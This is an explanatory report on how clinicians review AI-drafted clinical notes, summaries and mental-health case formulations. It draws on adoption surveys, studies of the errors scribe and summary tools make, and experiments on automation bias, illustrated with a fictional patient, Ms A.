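# Human review of AI-written clinical summaries and formulations: who checks them and how far to defer

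## What the tools do and what clinical review means

Clinicians increasingly use artificial intelligence (AI) to write about their patients. Software can turn a consultation into a note, condense a long record into a page, propose diagnoses, and write an explanation of why a person has become unwell. Most rules for its use rely on a single safeguard, a clinician's check of the text before it enters the record or guides care. How the clinician checks the text depends on what the software has written. In mental health care, the text often interprets a patient's story, and there may be no single right answer to check it against.

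### The tools

Clinical decision support is software that gives a clinician information or recommendations about a particular patient's care, such as a warning that two prescribed drugs interact. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Mental Health* (2026), a guide for primary care providers, lists triage (including assessing suicide severity), remote diagnosis and monitoring, and personalised treatment planning as uses in mental health. Whether a product is legally a medical device is a separate question.

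Many of the newer tools run on a large language model, a program that predicts the next words using patterns learned from a very large body of text. "Generative AI" is the wider term for models that produce new text, images or code, and ChatGPT is the best-known product. Given notes and an instruction, a large language model can write a summary, a referral letter or a list of possible diagnoses. Stoiacovici, Tănase and colleagues (2026) point out in *Trusted but Not Fully Verified*, a survey of staff at a Romanian hospital, that the model's prose is fluent whether or not it is correct. A reader therefore cannot judge the text's accuracy by how well it is written.

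An ambient scribe records a consultation and writes the clinical note from it. Meijer and de Jong (2026), in *Transforming Cardiology with AI*, describe three steps: a microphone captures the conversation, speech recognition software transcribes it, and a large language model drafts a structured note from the transcript. The software may transcribe a drug name wrongly, or the model may write a misleading note from an accurate transcript. *Accelerating ambient AI scribe enterprise-scale deployment*, an account of the Cleveland Clinic's experience, says the clinician's job is then to "review, edit, and sign" the note. Any summary, note or formulation that an AI tool writes is only a draft until a clinician has approved it.

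### The case of Ms A

Ms A, a fictional 34-year-old patient, is referred to a mental health service for low mood. During the assessment, she mentions once that her partner controls her money. She also says that she stopped taking sertraline, an antidepressant, because of side effects, and that she took an overdose at 19.

An AI tool then drafts a summary and a formulation from the interview. The draft omits the partner and describes Ms A as "non-adherent", the clinical term for a patient who does not take treatment as prescribed. It also states as fact that perfectionism maintains her low mood.

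A clinician who read only the draft would have no reason to suspect that it left out the patient's partner. Going back to the interview would let the clinician correct that omission, but rereading the interview could not establish that perfectionism maintains her low mood.

### Four outputs and how to check them

A transcript is a word-for-word record of what people said. The reviewer checks it against the recording, or against memory if there is no recording. Each check nearly always has a right answer, since Ms A either said "sertraline" or said something else. The work is tedious but requires little clinical judgement.

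A summary includes only part of the source record (the interview, transcript, notes and letters behind it), so the reviewer has to make two checks. The first is to compare each statement in the draft with the record to find fabrications, which are statements that nothing in the record supports. The second is to go through the record looking for omissions, which are relevant facts that the draft leaves out. Omissions are harder to find because nothing in the draft shows that they are missing, and the reviewer has to judge what is relevant. For example, a remark about who controls the household money might reasonably be left out of a note about a sprained ankle, but it should stay in an assessment of low mood.

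A diagnosis places the patient in a category, which can be wrong even when the summary is faithful. Psychiatric categories have published criteria, chiefly in the *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders* (DSM) and the *International Classification of Diseases* (ICD), so a reviewer can check whether the recorded symptoms meet the criteria and whether another condition would fit as well.

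Doctors disagree about diagnoses even with criteria to hand. Boberg, Henriksen and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of psychiatric diagnoses in the 21st century*, gave written cases to 1,038 doctors working in adult psychiatry in 19 countries. Each doctor received up to two of nine cases and chose from a list of 30 disorders. Two doctors reading the same case agreed about 55% of the time, compared with about 13% expected by chance. Years of experience made no significant difference. For the case of depression, 88% chose the reference diagnosis, but only 37% to 54% did so for the three cases of schizophrenia. The doctors interpreted the same written facts differently, so interviewing style cannot explain the disagreement. When a reviewer disagrees with an AI's diagnosis, it may be like one colleague disagreeing with another.

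A case formulation goes further than any of these by giving a short written account of why this patient has these problems now and what keeps them going. The reviewer still has to check its facts against the source record, but its central claims are about causes, which the reviewer can seldom settle from that record.

### What a formulation contains, and why two can differ

A diagnosis alone is often little help in deciding what to do for a particular patient. Macneil, Hasty and colleagues (2012) note in *Is diagnosis enough to guide interventions in mental health?* that two people can share a psychiatric diagnosis but few or no symptoms. They recommend using formulation to answer three questions: why this person, why this problem, and why now. A popular layout, the "Five Ps", starts with the presenting problem, meaning the difficulties as the patient and the clinician see them, and then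 sorts possible explanations under four headings.

- Predisposing factors make a person vulnerable in the first place. Examples are a family history of mental illness, early trauma, or long-held beliefs about oneself.
- Precipitating factors come shortly before the problem begins, such as a bereavement, a debt or a period of drug use.
- Perpetuating factors keep the problem going. Avoidance does this in anxiety disorders, and withdrawal from other people does it in depression.
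- Protective factors are the strengths and supports that soften the problem, including friends, skills and interests.

Ms A's three statements loosely fit this layout. The overdose at 19 shows that she was in serious distress long before the present episode, which suggests some underlying vulnerability. Stopping sertraline may have precipitated the low mood, if the dates fit. Her partner's control of her money may perpetuate it, and so may perfectionism, if there is evidence of it. She has not yet mentioned any protective factors, so a clinician would have to ask about them.

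One competent clinician might focus the formulation on Ms A's partner, reasoning that her mood stays low because she cannot spend her own money and so has few ways of changing her situation. Another might focus on the sertraline, proposing that it had controlled an older depression, which returned when she stopped taking it. Both accounts are consistent with everything Ms A said, but the first calls for careful questions about her safety at home and the second for a treatment she can tolerate.

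Some of this variation comes from training, because a cognitive behavioural therapist and a psychodynamic one look for different mechanisms. Some also comes from limits in the evidence. According to *What is formulation in psychiatry?*, each factor in a formulation should rest on evidence that it can cause the problem. The article acknowledges that this standard is hard to meet, because the causes are often unknown or many causes each have a small effect, and because the research describes groups rather than individuals. Even a well-established link between perfectionism and depression would not show that perfectionism maintains this woman's low mood.

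A reliability study, *Psychodynamic case formulations without technical language*, gives an idea of how much clinicians' formulations can differ. Experienced clinicians wrote plain-language formulations from a comprehensive interview. When judges compared matched formulations, they rated only a little more than half of the phrases as similar in meaning. The judges' ratings were reliable, so careless reading probably doesn't explain the result.

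Some formulations are still better than others. Macneil and colleagues report that training and experience affect quality, and that even brief training produced formulations that raters judged more comprehensive and precise. A formulation is deficient if it contains a factual error, leaves out an important fact, or presents a guess as a finding. *A new conception and subsequent taxonomy of clinical psychological problems* treats formulation as a hypothesis-driven procedure, and clinicians expect to revise the hypothesis as they learn more. The reviewer of a machine-written formulation should therefore ask whether the facts are right and complete, whether the explanation is plausible for this patient, whether another explanation would fit equally well, and whether the wording reflects the remaining uncertainty.

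### Review, sign-off and deference

Review means checking a draft against the source record and one's own clinical judgement, and correcting it where needed. The reviewer is the person who does this before the draft enters the record or guides care. Sign-off is the recorded act by which the reviewer accepts the draft and takes responsibility for it.

Review and sign-off are separate steps, because a name and a time at the foot of a note do not prove that anyone compared the note with the interview. In the Romanian survey, Stoiacovici and colleagues asked 56 regular users of generative AI what share of its output they verified line by line before putting it in the record. The average answer was 70%, which leaves nearly a third of the output without a full check. This figure is the users' own estimate and comes from one hospital.

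Deference is the weight a reviewer gives to the machine's output relative to their own judgement. Reviewers can defer too much, accepting output that is wrong (over-reliance), or too little, rejecting output that is right (under-reliance). A psychologist who signs the draft about Ms A and plans her therapy around perfectionism is over-relying on the tool. If the tool correctly suggested a depressive disorder and the psychologist dismissed this because it came from a machine, that would also be a failure of review and could harm Ms A.

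Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated suggestions. A reviewer may follow wrong advice, which researchers call an error of commission, or fail to act because no prompt appears, which they call an error of omission. Ms A's draft could lead to both. A reviewer may accept its sentence on perfectionism, and may not ask about her safety because the draft doesn't mention her partner. Experiments have measured how often clinicians make these errors.

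The aim is calibrated reliance, which means deferring to the tool more when its output is more likely to be right in the case at hand. A reviewer might sensibly trust a tool to record the name of a drug but give much less weight to its explanation of why a patient is unhappy. A reviewer who simply trusts or distrusts AI in general would treat both outputs the same way.

### How many clinicians use these tools

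Some of the best evidence on how AI use has changed over time comes from British general practitioners (GPs), because the same research group has surveyed them every year through the same professional website. In January 2025, 25% of the 1,005 GPs surveyed had used generative AI in clinical practice, up from 20% a year earlier (Blease, Hagström and colleagues, 2025, *General practitioners' adoption of generative artificial intelligence in clinical practice*). In January 2026, the share was 52% of 1,004 GPs (Blease, Garcia Sanchez and colleagues, 2026, *Generative artificial intelligence adoption and the future of the primary care profession*).

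| UK general practitioners | January 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Used generative AI in clinical practice | 25% (249 of 1,005) | 52% (522 of 1,004) |
| *Of those users:* | | |
| Notes during the consultation, e.g. ambient scribes | not listed | 41% |
| Notes after the consultation | 35% | 30% |
| Differential diagnosis (a list of possible diagnoses) | 27% | 28% |
| Treatment options | 24% | 27% |
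| Summaries or timelines from earlier records | 15% | 12% |

The share of users who ask for possible diagnoses hardly changed, but the number of users doubled, so about one in seven of all the GPs surveyed in 2026 had used generative AI for this purpose. Scribes probably account for a good part of the growth. The number of GPs naming Heidi Health, a scribe product, rose from 44 to 242, although in 2025 they had to write in the name. Both surveys sampled doctors active on one website, who may be keener on technology than their colleagues, so the trend is more reliable than the exact percentages. In the 2025 survey, 95% of GPs had received no training in these tools from their employer.

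*Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) analysed a national survey of 2,203 hospitals. In 2025, 77% of hospitals used generative AI, 73% had ambient documentation, 54% used AI of some kind for clinical decision support, and 34% used it to generate discharge summaries. A hospital counts as a user even if only a few of its doctors have the tool. The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) found that 72% of physicians used at least one AI application, from a broad list that included translation. Fewer used AI for tasks closer to the subject of this report: 30% for discharge instructions, care plans or progress notes, 28% for chart summaries, and 17% for help with diagnosis.

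Figures for mental health professionals vary more, partly because the surveys asked about different things. More than 2,000 psychiatrists in the United States and Canada answered the American Psychiatric Association's *How AI is Being Used in Psychiatry* (2026); 20% used AI for clinical notes and 40% had not used it in their practice. Among American psychologists, 56% used AI tools in their practices in 2025, up from 29% the year before, according to an American Psychological Association survey reported by Michigan Public (2025). In Sweden, *Generative AI Adoption Among Swedish Psychologists and Psychology Master's Students* (Vernmark and Andersson, 2026) found that 30.5% of respondents used generative AI at work every day or every week, while more than a third had never done so. The Swedish respondents used it most often to look things up and check facts. Much less is known about how often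 psychologists use it to draft formulations.

Drafts like Ms A's are thus already ordinary in general practice and are becoming so in mental health care. A service that uses such a draft has to decide who should check it: the clinician who heard Ms A mention her partner, a supervisor who did not, or Ms A herself. It also has to decide how far that person should defer to what the AI wrote.

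## How machine-written summaries and formulations go wrong

Tools that write about a patient from a recording work in stages, each of which can add its own kind of error. Gülegen, Haaf and colleagues (2026), in *AI-generated documentation of psychiatric interviews*, tested a smartphone application, QUIXXS, on six simulated admission interviews in which colleagues and volunteers played the patients. Like other scribes, it transcribes the recording and has a large language model, in this case GPT-4, write from the transcript. The model extracts the medically relevant information from each five-minute segment and joins the partial summaries, and the software then sorts the result into the fields of a report template. An early mistake can reach the report in the same fluent prose as everything else.

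### From speech to transcript

Researchers usually measure transcription errors by the word error rate, which is the number of words the software substitutes, drops or adds, divided by the number of words spoken. It averaged 9.44% across the six interviews, or roughly 250 errors in an interview of about 2,700 words. Most of these errors probably did no harm, but a few changed the clinical picture. One patient said that her relationship had ended five to six months earlier, around the time her depression began, but the software transcribed "months" as "years". Another correctly spelled "radio" backwards, a test of concentration, but the transcript included only three of the five letters, which suggested an impairment he did not have.

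Ms A's draft names her drug correctly. If the software had misheard her age at the overdose as "ninety", the error would have been obvious in a note about a 34-year-old, but "twenty-nine" would have seemed plausible.

AI can also attribute information to the wrong person. In *Errors in AI-Transformed Patient-Centered Mental Health Documentation Written by Psychiatrists*, Ozkara Menekseoglu, Weibezahl and colleagues (2026) used GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, to rewrite 63 psychiatric notes in language suitable for patients. One original note recorded that a patient's mother visited daily and that the patient found it hard to set boundaries. The rewritten version attributed this difficulty to the patient's father.

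When the software works from a recording, the risk of error starts earlier because it also has to work out who is speaking. This could be how perfectionism got into Ms A's draft. If the clinician asked whether she was a perfectionist and she answered "not really", the software could have attributed the clinician's word to her and included it in the draft.

### Choosing facts and shortening them

The next step is deciding what to leave out of the note. *For the record*, a 2026 review of voice technology in dentistry and wider healthcare, points out that this takes judgement. At this step, Ms A's draft lost her only remark about her partner's control of her money.

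In the QUIXXS study, the software's reports left out an average of 33.5 items per interview that were in the recordings, compared with 6.3 for the clinicians' own reports. *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes* compared six scribes for primary care, and all six left out words or content at least once.

Shortening can also keep a fact but lose the detail that gave it meaning. One simulated patient described studies, a break in employment, distant friends and contact with family, and the QUIXXS report reduced much of this to phrases such as "Often feels lonely". In the rewritten psychiatric notes, "No suicidality" became "does not express any suicidal thoughts". Suicidality also covers intentions and behaviour, so the new wording reports less than the psychiatrist had established.

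Some rewording is harmless. In *Clinician and simulated patient perspectives on ambient AI scribes in psychiatric consultations*, a scribe turned an everyday exchange about hearing voices into "denied auditory hallucinations", which means the same thing. But participants also reported a note that wrongly described a patient's affect, or visible emotion, as "euphoric".

Ms A stopped sertraline because of side effects, but her draft describes her only as "non-adherent". The word leaves out her reason and suggests she is uncooperative, so the next clinician may urge her to take her tablets instead of considering a different drug.

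### Adding causes and finishing the prose

Models also add connections that are not in the source record. *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries* (Shemtob, Nouri and colleagues, 2025) describes a GPT-4 summary which stated that a doctor had increased a patient's diabetes medication because the diabetes was getting worse. According to the record, the doctor increased it because the patient had tolerated the lower dose, and nobody had yet repeated the blood test. QUIXXS similarly reported that a patient took mirtazapine, an antidepressant, "against sleep problems". The doctor had prescribed it for depression, and better sleep was a welcome effect.

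Clinicians meet the same problem in practice. *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*, an outpatient trial, reports that 16% of surveyed staff saw bias in the notes, including a pull towards particular diagnoses and their typical features. One doctor complained that the tool "jumped to conclusions that were not my own".

A formulation consists largely of causal claims, so a tool that writes one can present a guess as a fact in many places. *InsightFlow* (Gupta, Adhikary and colleagues, 2026) describes one such system. It first prompts Llama-3 8B, a small open model, to list the presenting problems and the predisposing, precipitating and perpetuating factors in an intake interview. It then takes the factors in pairs and asks the model whether the first causes the second. The model can answer only TRUE or FALSE, with no option for "possibly", and every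 TRUE becomes an arrow in a diagram. If a system like this listed both perfectionism and low mood for Ms A, a single TRUE would produce the causal claim in her draft.

The final prose can add meaning that the source notes lack. In the psychiatric notes, the model changed "forgot appointment, apologizes" to say that the patient "expressed regret", and it added that a family doctor's holiday "may impact their ongoing care". The code "n3" after a prescription for escitalopram 20 mg refers to the pack size, but the model rewrote it as "three times a day". The rewritten notes contained 39% more words than the originals, although the prompt told the model to include only information that the notes explicitly stated.

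### What the draft alone can reveal

A reviewer with clinical knowledge can catch some of these errors without opening the source record. Escitalopram three times a day would come to 60 mg, well above the usual daily maximum of 20 mg, and a psychiatrist should question it on sight. Other errors cannot be detected from the text alone. The table below gives an example of each main type, taken from Ms A's draft where possible and invented otherwise.

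| Error | Example for Ms A | Does the draft alone reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| Mishearing | Invented: overdose at 29 instead of 19 | Only when the result is implausible |
| Wrong speaker | Invented: the clinician's word "perfectionist" credited to Ms A | Rarely |
| Omission | Actual: her partner's control of her money | No |
| Fabrication | Invented: a follow-up appointment that nobody arranged | Only if it conflicts with something else in the draft |
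| Loaded wording | Actual: "non-adherent" | The word is visible, but her reason for stopping is not |
| Guess stated as fact | Actual: perfectionism maintains her low mood | Often, because the draft offers no evidence for the claim |

If a patient says "months" and the tool transcribes it as "years", a summary that repeats "years" will match the transcript. A reviewer can find the error only by checking the recording or asking the patient.

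### Formulations by machines and by clinicians

*A comparison of the quality of integrated case formulations* (Abbas, Fosker and colleagues, 2025) reports the most direct test of an AI tool against psychiatric trainees. Twenty trainees and trust-grade doctors (who hold posts outside a training programme) at an NHS trust in Leicestershire each wrote a formulation of one of three simulated cases (borderline personality disorder, bipolar disorder or obsessive-compulsive disorder). GPT-3.5 wrote three formulations of each case. The doctors and the model worked from the same written history, mental state examination and guide to the format.

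A consultant psychiatrist who did not know who had written each formulation scored them on an 18-item scale worth up to 36 points. Of these, 24 were for content (how fully the formulation covered the relevant information) and 12 for integration (how well it connected that information).

The doctors scored 8.3 points higher than the model on average (95% confidence interval 4.9 to 11.6). Most of the gap, 6.3 points, came from content, and the two groups did not differ significantly on integration. In the borderline personality disorder case, the difference in scores was not significant. The doctors took an average of 52.1 minutes and the model less than 10 seconds.

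The model was more accurate than the doctors. All its diagnoses were correct and its formulations contained no factual errors, whereas two of the doctors' formulations contained errors. One doctor assumed a reason for a change of medication, and another added a drug that the history did not mention.

The study included so few formulations that it could easily have missed a real difference in integration, and its only assessor was also an author of the paper. GPT-3.5 has long been superseded, so the 8.3-point gap is a poor guide to what current models can do. The absence of factual errors should also be interpreted with some caution, because the model worked from a clean written history and didn't have to interpret speech or identify who was talking.

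A formulation with no factual errors can still make unsound causal claims. The model's published formulation of the bipolar case lists stress, stopping medication and substance use as causes of the episode, but doesn't indicate how certain each one is.

A newer comparison, *Knowledge Graphs Based on Meta-Analysis Papers Improve the Quality of Case Formulation* (Yokotani, 2026), favoured the machine on some measures. It used 25 fictional accounts of parenting stress, drawn from Japanese blogs. For each account, a human expert wrote one formulation and Claude Sonnet 3.7 wrote four, each under a different set-up. In two of the set-ups, the model also received relevant findings from a knowledge graph, a network of linked statements that the researchers extracted from the titles and abstracts of 1,544 papers. A second expert, who did not know the source of each formulation, rated all 125 on seven-point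 scales.

| Average rating out of 7 | Claude alone | Claude with knowledge graph | Human expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 4.56 | 5.96 | 5.12 |
| Completeness | 4.60 | 6.12 | 4.32 |
| Feasibility | 4.76 | 5.48 | 5.12 |
| Consistency | 5.36 | 5.64 | 6.20 |

With the graph, Claude scored significantly higher than the expert on correctness and completeness, while the expert scored higher on consistency. Their feasibility scores did not differ significantly. The expert's texts averaged 542 characters, compared with 1,040 for Claude with the graph. Their shorter length may have lowered their completeness scores and revealed who wrote them.

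In a second set of ratings, the rater looked for 18 components of a good formulation and found perpetuating factors in no more than 8% of the texts from any group, including the expert's. So most of these formulations scored well without explaining what keeps the problem going.

Gupta and colleagues tested whether a machine's formulation differs from a clinician's more than two clinicians' differ from each other. Two clinicians drew causal diagrams for each of 46 intake interviews, and InsightFlow generated one for each interview. On a 0-to-1 measure of how similar two diagrams are in shape, the clinicians' diagrams averaged 0.45 with each other. The machine's averaged 0.38 with one set of clinicians' diagrams and 0.43 with the other. For half of the interviews, the machine's diagram was more similar to each clinician's than the clinicians' were to each other, and for the other half it was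 less similar.

The machine's diagrams had slightly more links for their size and many more closed triangles of causes, about 1.06 per diagram compared with 0.40 and 0.14 for the clinicians. Clinicians tended to draw chains, committing to one line of explanation, while the machine drew webs in which more things cause each other. A reviewer may find such a web hard to fault but of little use in choosing a treatment.

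This result shows that the machine's diagrams resemble clinicians' diagrams, but not whether either kind is correct. The expert ratings do not show this either, because the experts who scored the diagrams agreed with each other barely more often than expected by chance.

### Psychiatric interviews and notes

Gülegen and colleagues counted factual errors by comparing each report with the recording, item by item. The clinicians' reports were correct on 94% of items and those written by the QUIXXS software on 78%. The software matched the clinicians on family history but did much worse on psychopathology, the signs and symptoms of mental disorder, where it scored 74% against their 96%. In one interview, the clinician wrongly recorded that the patient had remembered all three words in a memory test, while the software got this right. Six simulated interviews are too few to give a dependable error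 rate.

Ozkara Menekseoglu and colleagues counted 134 errors in a random sample of 20 of the rewritten psychiatric notes, or 6.7 per note. Speculation was the most common type, with 55 instances in 19 of the notes. They found no omissions, possibly because the prompt stressed keeping all the original content. The three psychiatrists who coded the errors agreed less well than researchers usually require, so the total is approximate.

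Newer models have done better at the underlying task of recognising symptoms. *Benchmarking large language models against practicing clinicians on psychopathological assessment* (Lenz, Naamanka and colleagues, 2026) compared ten models with 108 mostly early-career clinicians on three simulated interviews. The models read transcripts and the clinicians watched video, and both rated 100 signs and symptoms as present, absent or not assessable. The two best models, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, agreed with an expert panel on 72% of items, against an average of 68% for the clinicians.

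That is a good result for models that could not see or hear the patient, although the differences between GPT-5.1 and the clinicians in the individual interviews were not statistically significant. Clinicians also did better as a group than individually. Their most common answer was wrong on 69 of 300 items, while GPT-5.1 was wrong on 84.

The clinicians and the model made different mistakes. Clinicians tended to record a symptom as present or absent when the panel thought the interview gave no way of telling. GPT-5.1 more often marked an absent symptom as not assessable. It marked signs that a clinician has to observe, such as restlessness or blunted emotion, as not assessable in 17 of 27 ratings.

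QUIXXS also worked from transcripts alone, but it filled in movement-related signs and was often wrong about them. GPT-5.1 is much newer than the GPT-4 behind QUIXXS, but the difference in results may also come from the task, since Lenz and colleagues gave their models an explicit way to record that evidence was missing.

Serious errors have also reached people's official care records. CARE (2026), a British charity, describes Ada Lovelace Institute research on AI transcription in social work, where 85 local authorities use such tools. The reported problems included false warnings of suicidal ideation.

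### Summaries in other branches of medicine

Error rates for general medical notes range from about 1% to more than half, largely because researchers count different things. *Beyond human ears*, a commentary on ambient scribes, notes that some studies count only factual inaccuracies as fabrications, while others also include inconsistencies and omissions.

Error rates also depend on whether errors are counted per sentence or per note. According to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, Asgari and colleagues had clinicians check 12,999 sentences and found a fabrication rate of 1.47% and an omission rate of 3.45%. They judged 44% of the fabrications serious enough to affect diagnosis or management. If fabrications fell at random, a rate of 1.47% per sentence would mean that about a quarter of all 20-sentence notes contained at least one.

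Error rates look much higher when counted by whole document. In *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (Williams, Bains and colleagues, 2025), doctors compared 100 GPT-4 summaries with the original emergency notes. Only 33% were free of error. The doctors found fabrications in 42%, omissions of relevant information in 47% and inaccuracies in 10%. Several fabrications were follow-up arrangements that nobody had made, and one summary omitted a concern about a paracetamol overdose.

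Most errors were minor, with an average potential for harm of 0.57 on a scale from 0 to 7. In about a third of the fabrications, the model filled in words that researchers had blacked out to protect patients' identities. This would not happen in ordinary use.

Studies that compare AI summaries with clinicians' own are more favourable to AI, partly because clinicians also make mistakes. Shemtob and colleagues had family doctors and GPT-4 summarise 70 simulated general practice records. Other doctors, who could see the full records, rated the clinicians' summaries slightly higher overall, at 7.39 out of 10 against 7.00. They found 11 inaccuracies in the AI summaries and 12 in the clinicians'. They rated the AI summaries better at including important information, but far more likely to contain unnecessary detail. The raters correctly guessed the author about 90% of the time, so their opinions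 of AI could have influenced the scores.

*Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* (Mehri, Nadalini and colleagues, 2026) compared 292 pairs of summaries at a Dutch hospital, with one in each pair written by a physician and the other by GPT-4o. Both groups had a median total score of 14 out of 15. The AI summaries were more concise but less complete, and 20 of them scored 2 or less out of 5 for completeness. Both raters said they would trust the physician's summary in 95.5% of cases and the AI's in 85.3%.

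The Dutch raters identified no fabrications, which seems inconsistent with the 42% that Williams and colleagues found. The difference may be partly because GPT-4o is a newer model and had no blacked-out text to fill in. But the raters also did not have the full patient record, so they could not recognise a plausible invention.

In *Large language model-generated clinical summaries in emergency departments* (Golchini, Mehandru and colleagues, 2026), emergency physicians compared 99 pairs of "one-liners", the single sentences that open emergency notes. Each pair had one written by GPT-4o and one by a physician. The reviewers rated GPT-4o's sentences higher for accuracy (4.18 against 3.40 out of 5), completeness and usefulness. They preferred GPT-4o's in 50 pairs and the physicians' in 38.

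The raters judged both versions against the earlier hospital notes the model had worked from. The treating physicians had also talked to the patient, so anything they learned at the bedside could look unsupported. The researchers therefore regard the model's lead as an upper limit. In early trials the model also confused dates, presenting long-standing conditions as new and old test results as current. Adding worked examples to the prompt reduced these errors but did not eliminate them.

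All these comparisons mostly score summaries on their medical content. Lizarazo Jimenez, Claros and colleagues (2026), in *Patient-Centered Summarization Framework for AI Clinical Summarization*, looked for the kind of fact that was lost from Ms A's draft. They asked patients and clinicians what a summary should say about a person's life, and identified five areas: daily routines, support, health goals and challenges, emotional health, and sources of meaning. They then tested five small open models on 72 consultations about atrial fibrillation, a heart rhythm disorder.

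The conversations touched on an average of 3.6 patient-centred topics, of which the best model's summaries captured an average of 0.8. Nearly half of its summaries (35 of 72) captured none, and some included drugs or procedures that nobody had mentioned. For privacy, the researchers chose models that could run on a hospital's own computers, and larger commercial models might do better. Clinicians wrote the human summaries used for comparison by following a guideline on what to include, so ordinary clinical notes might do worse.

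## Whether clinicians catch the errors

Review protects patients only if the reviewer notices the errors. In experiments, clinicians catch some errors in AI output, but wrong advice still makes them less accurate, even when they have been trained in AI's limits. Most of these experiments asked clinicians for a diagnosis, and far fewer looked at how they correct a note.

### Why reviewers miss errors

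Anchoring is the tendency to give too much weight to the first piece of information one receives. A clinician who reads Ms A's draft before thinking about her case starts with its explanation, that perfectionism is keeping her mood low. They may then adjust that explanation slightly instead of asking what else could be responsible.

Researchers can measure the pull of advice when the judgement is a number. They record a person's first estimate, show the advice, and record the final estimate. The "weight of advice" is the distance the person moved, divided by the distance between their first estimate and the advice:

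weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a psychiatrist puts the chance that Ms A has bipolar disorder at 20%, an AI tool puts it at 60%, and the psychiatrist then settles on 40%. The psychiatrist has moved 20 points across a 40-point gap, so the weight given to the tool's estimate is 20 ÷ 40, or 0.5. A weight of 0 means the psychiatrist ignored the tool, and a weight of 1 means they adopted its figure.

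Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) write in *Stuck on Suggestions* that moving halfway from one's own estimate towards advice is generally sensible if the advice is well-intentioned and independent of that estimate. People usually move only about 30% of the way, they note, but general practitioners assessing cancer risk with an AI tool moved about 54%. These percentages measure how far people defer to advice, but not whether the advice was good enough to justify it.

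In one experiment, 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI's estimates on view. The AI's estimate influenced the final answer nearly as much as the expert's own earlier estimate did. The experts became more accurate overall, but in about 7% of cases they abandoned a correct judgement after seeing wrong AI advice.

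The experts had limited time for half of the images, and the AI influenced them more on those. Harmful reversals were no more frequent under time pressure, but the resulting answers were further from the truth. More experienced experts relied on the AI less.

When clinicians see the AI's answer also matters. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes a 2026 study in which nearly 800 people, from members of the public to primary care physicians, used an AI tool that diagnosed skin conditions and explained its reasoning. Physicians' accuracy held steady even when the tool gave a wrong answer with a convincing explanation, but they deferred to the tool more when they saw its answer before forming their own. A supervisor who first learns about Ms A from the scribe's draft may therefore defer to it more than the clinician who has just interviewed her, who will usually have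 formed some view of her before the draft appears.

Fluent prose may also make a reviewer less careful, because people tend to take good writing as a sign of accuracy. In the same study, the tool's explanations improved laypeople's accuracy by about 13% when the tool was right and reduced it by about 21% when the tool was wrong. Medical students deferred to wrong advice more than experienced doctors did. Orson Xu, who led the study, suggests that experts can test an explanation against what they already know, while novices may treat it as evidence. The effect of fluency on clinicians is less certain. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, calls fluency a plausible cause of automation bias but found no studies that had tested this directly.

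It is hard to stay alert for rare errors. Asgari and colleagues found that 1.47% of sentences in AI-written notes were fabrications. At that rate, a reviewer reads about 67 sound sentences for each fabricated one. A long run of correct notes is a fair reason to trust the tool, but it also makes careful checking feel like wasted effort.

### How an experiment isolates automation bias

When a doctor and an AI make the same mistake, the doctor may not have copied it, because some cases mislead both. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, a randomised study, doctors' errors matched the AI's wrong advice 56.9% of the time when they could see the advice and 40.4% of the time when it was hidden, a difference that was not statistically significant. The 56.9% figure alone is therefore not strong evidence of over-reliance.

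An experiment therefore needs a comparison. Researchers can randomly divide reviewers into two groups and give both the same cases, but plant errors in the advice that one group receives. Because the groups are random, any difference in accuracy beyond what chance would produce comes from the errors.

Another method is to record each reviewer's answer before showing the advice, then count how often the reviewer changes a right answer to a wrong one. Researchers call such a change a negative consultation. Rosbach and colleagues measured their 7% this way, and they cite earlier medical studies with rates of 6% to 11%.

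Neither method shows that the problem is specific to AI. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which people wrote all the advice, but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Wrong advice made doctors significantly less accurate whether or not it had the AI label. A consultant reading a trainee's formulation may therefore face much the same problem as one reading an AI's.

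### The Lahore trial

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports the results of a trial, registered by Lahore University of Management Sciences, that tested whether doctors trained in AI would still follow its mistakes. *Trust or Verify?* had set out the trial's aims and design beforehand. The 44 participants, physicians from several institutions in Pakistan, had all completed a 20-hour course on what large language models can do, how to prompt them, and how to evaluate their output critically.

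In a trial run between June and August 2025, each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could choose to consult GPT-4o's recommendations and their usual reference sources. Half of the physicians, chosen at random, had access to unaltered recommendations. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. The trial's registration, Lahore University of Management Sciences' *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, describes these errors as subtle but detectable by a trained doctor.

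Three doctors scored the answers without knowing which group each physician belonged to. They marked the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each one, and the proposed next steps.

| Lahore trial | Clean advice (22 physicians) | Errors in 3 of 6 cases (22 physicians) | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
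| Correct top diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

The effect of reading a wrong recommendation was probably larger than the difference between these averages. Half of the second group's cases came with sound advice. If the two groups did equally well on those, the difference on the other three cases would have been about twice as large. Also, according to NEJM Clinician, only about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, so some physicians never saw the errors.

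The trial had no group working without AI, so the gap could reflect clean advice helping physicians, flawed advice making them do worse than they would have alone, or both. It also had no untrained group, so the course may have helped somewhat, but it did not fully protect physicians from flawed advice. A later Lahore trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested a prompt meant to make doctors more careful.

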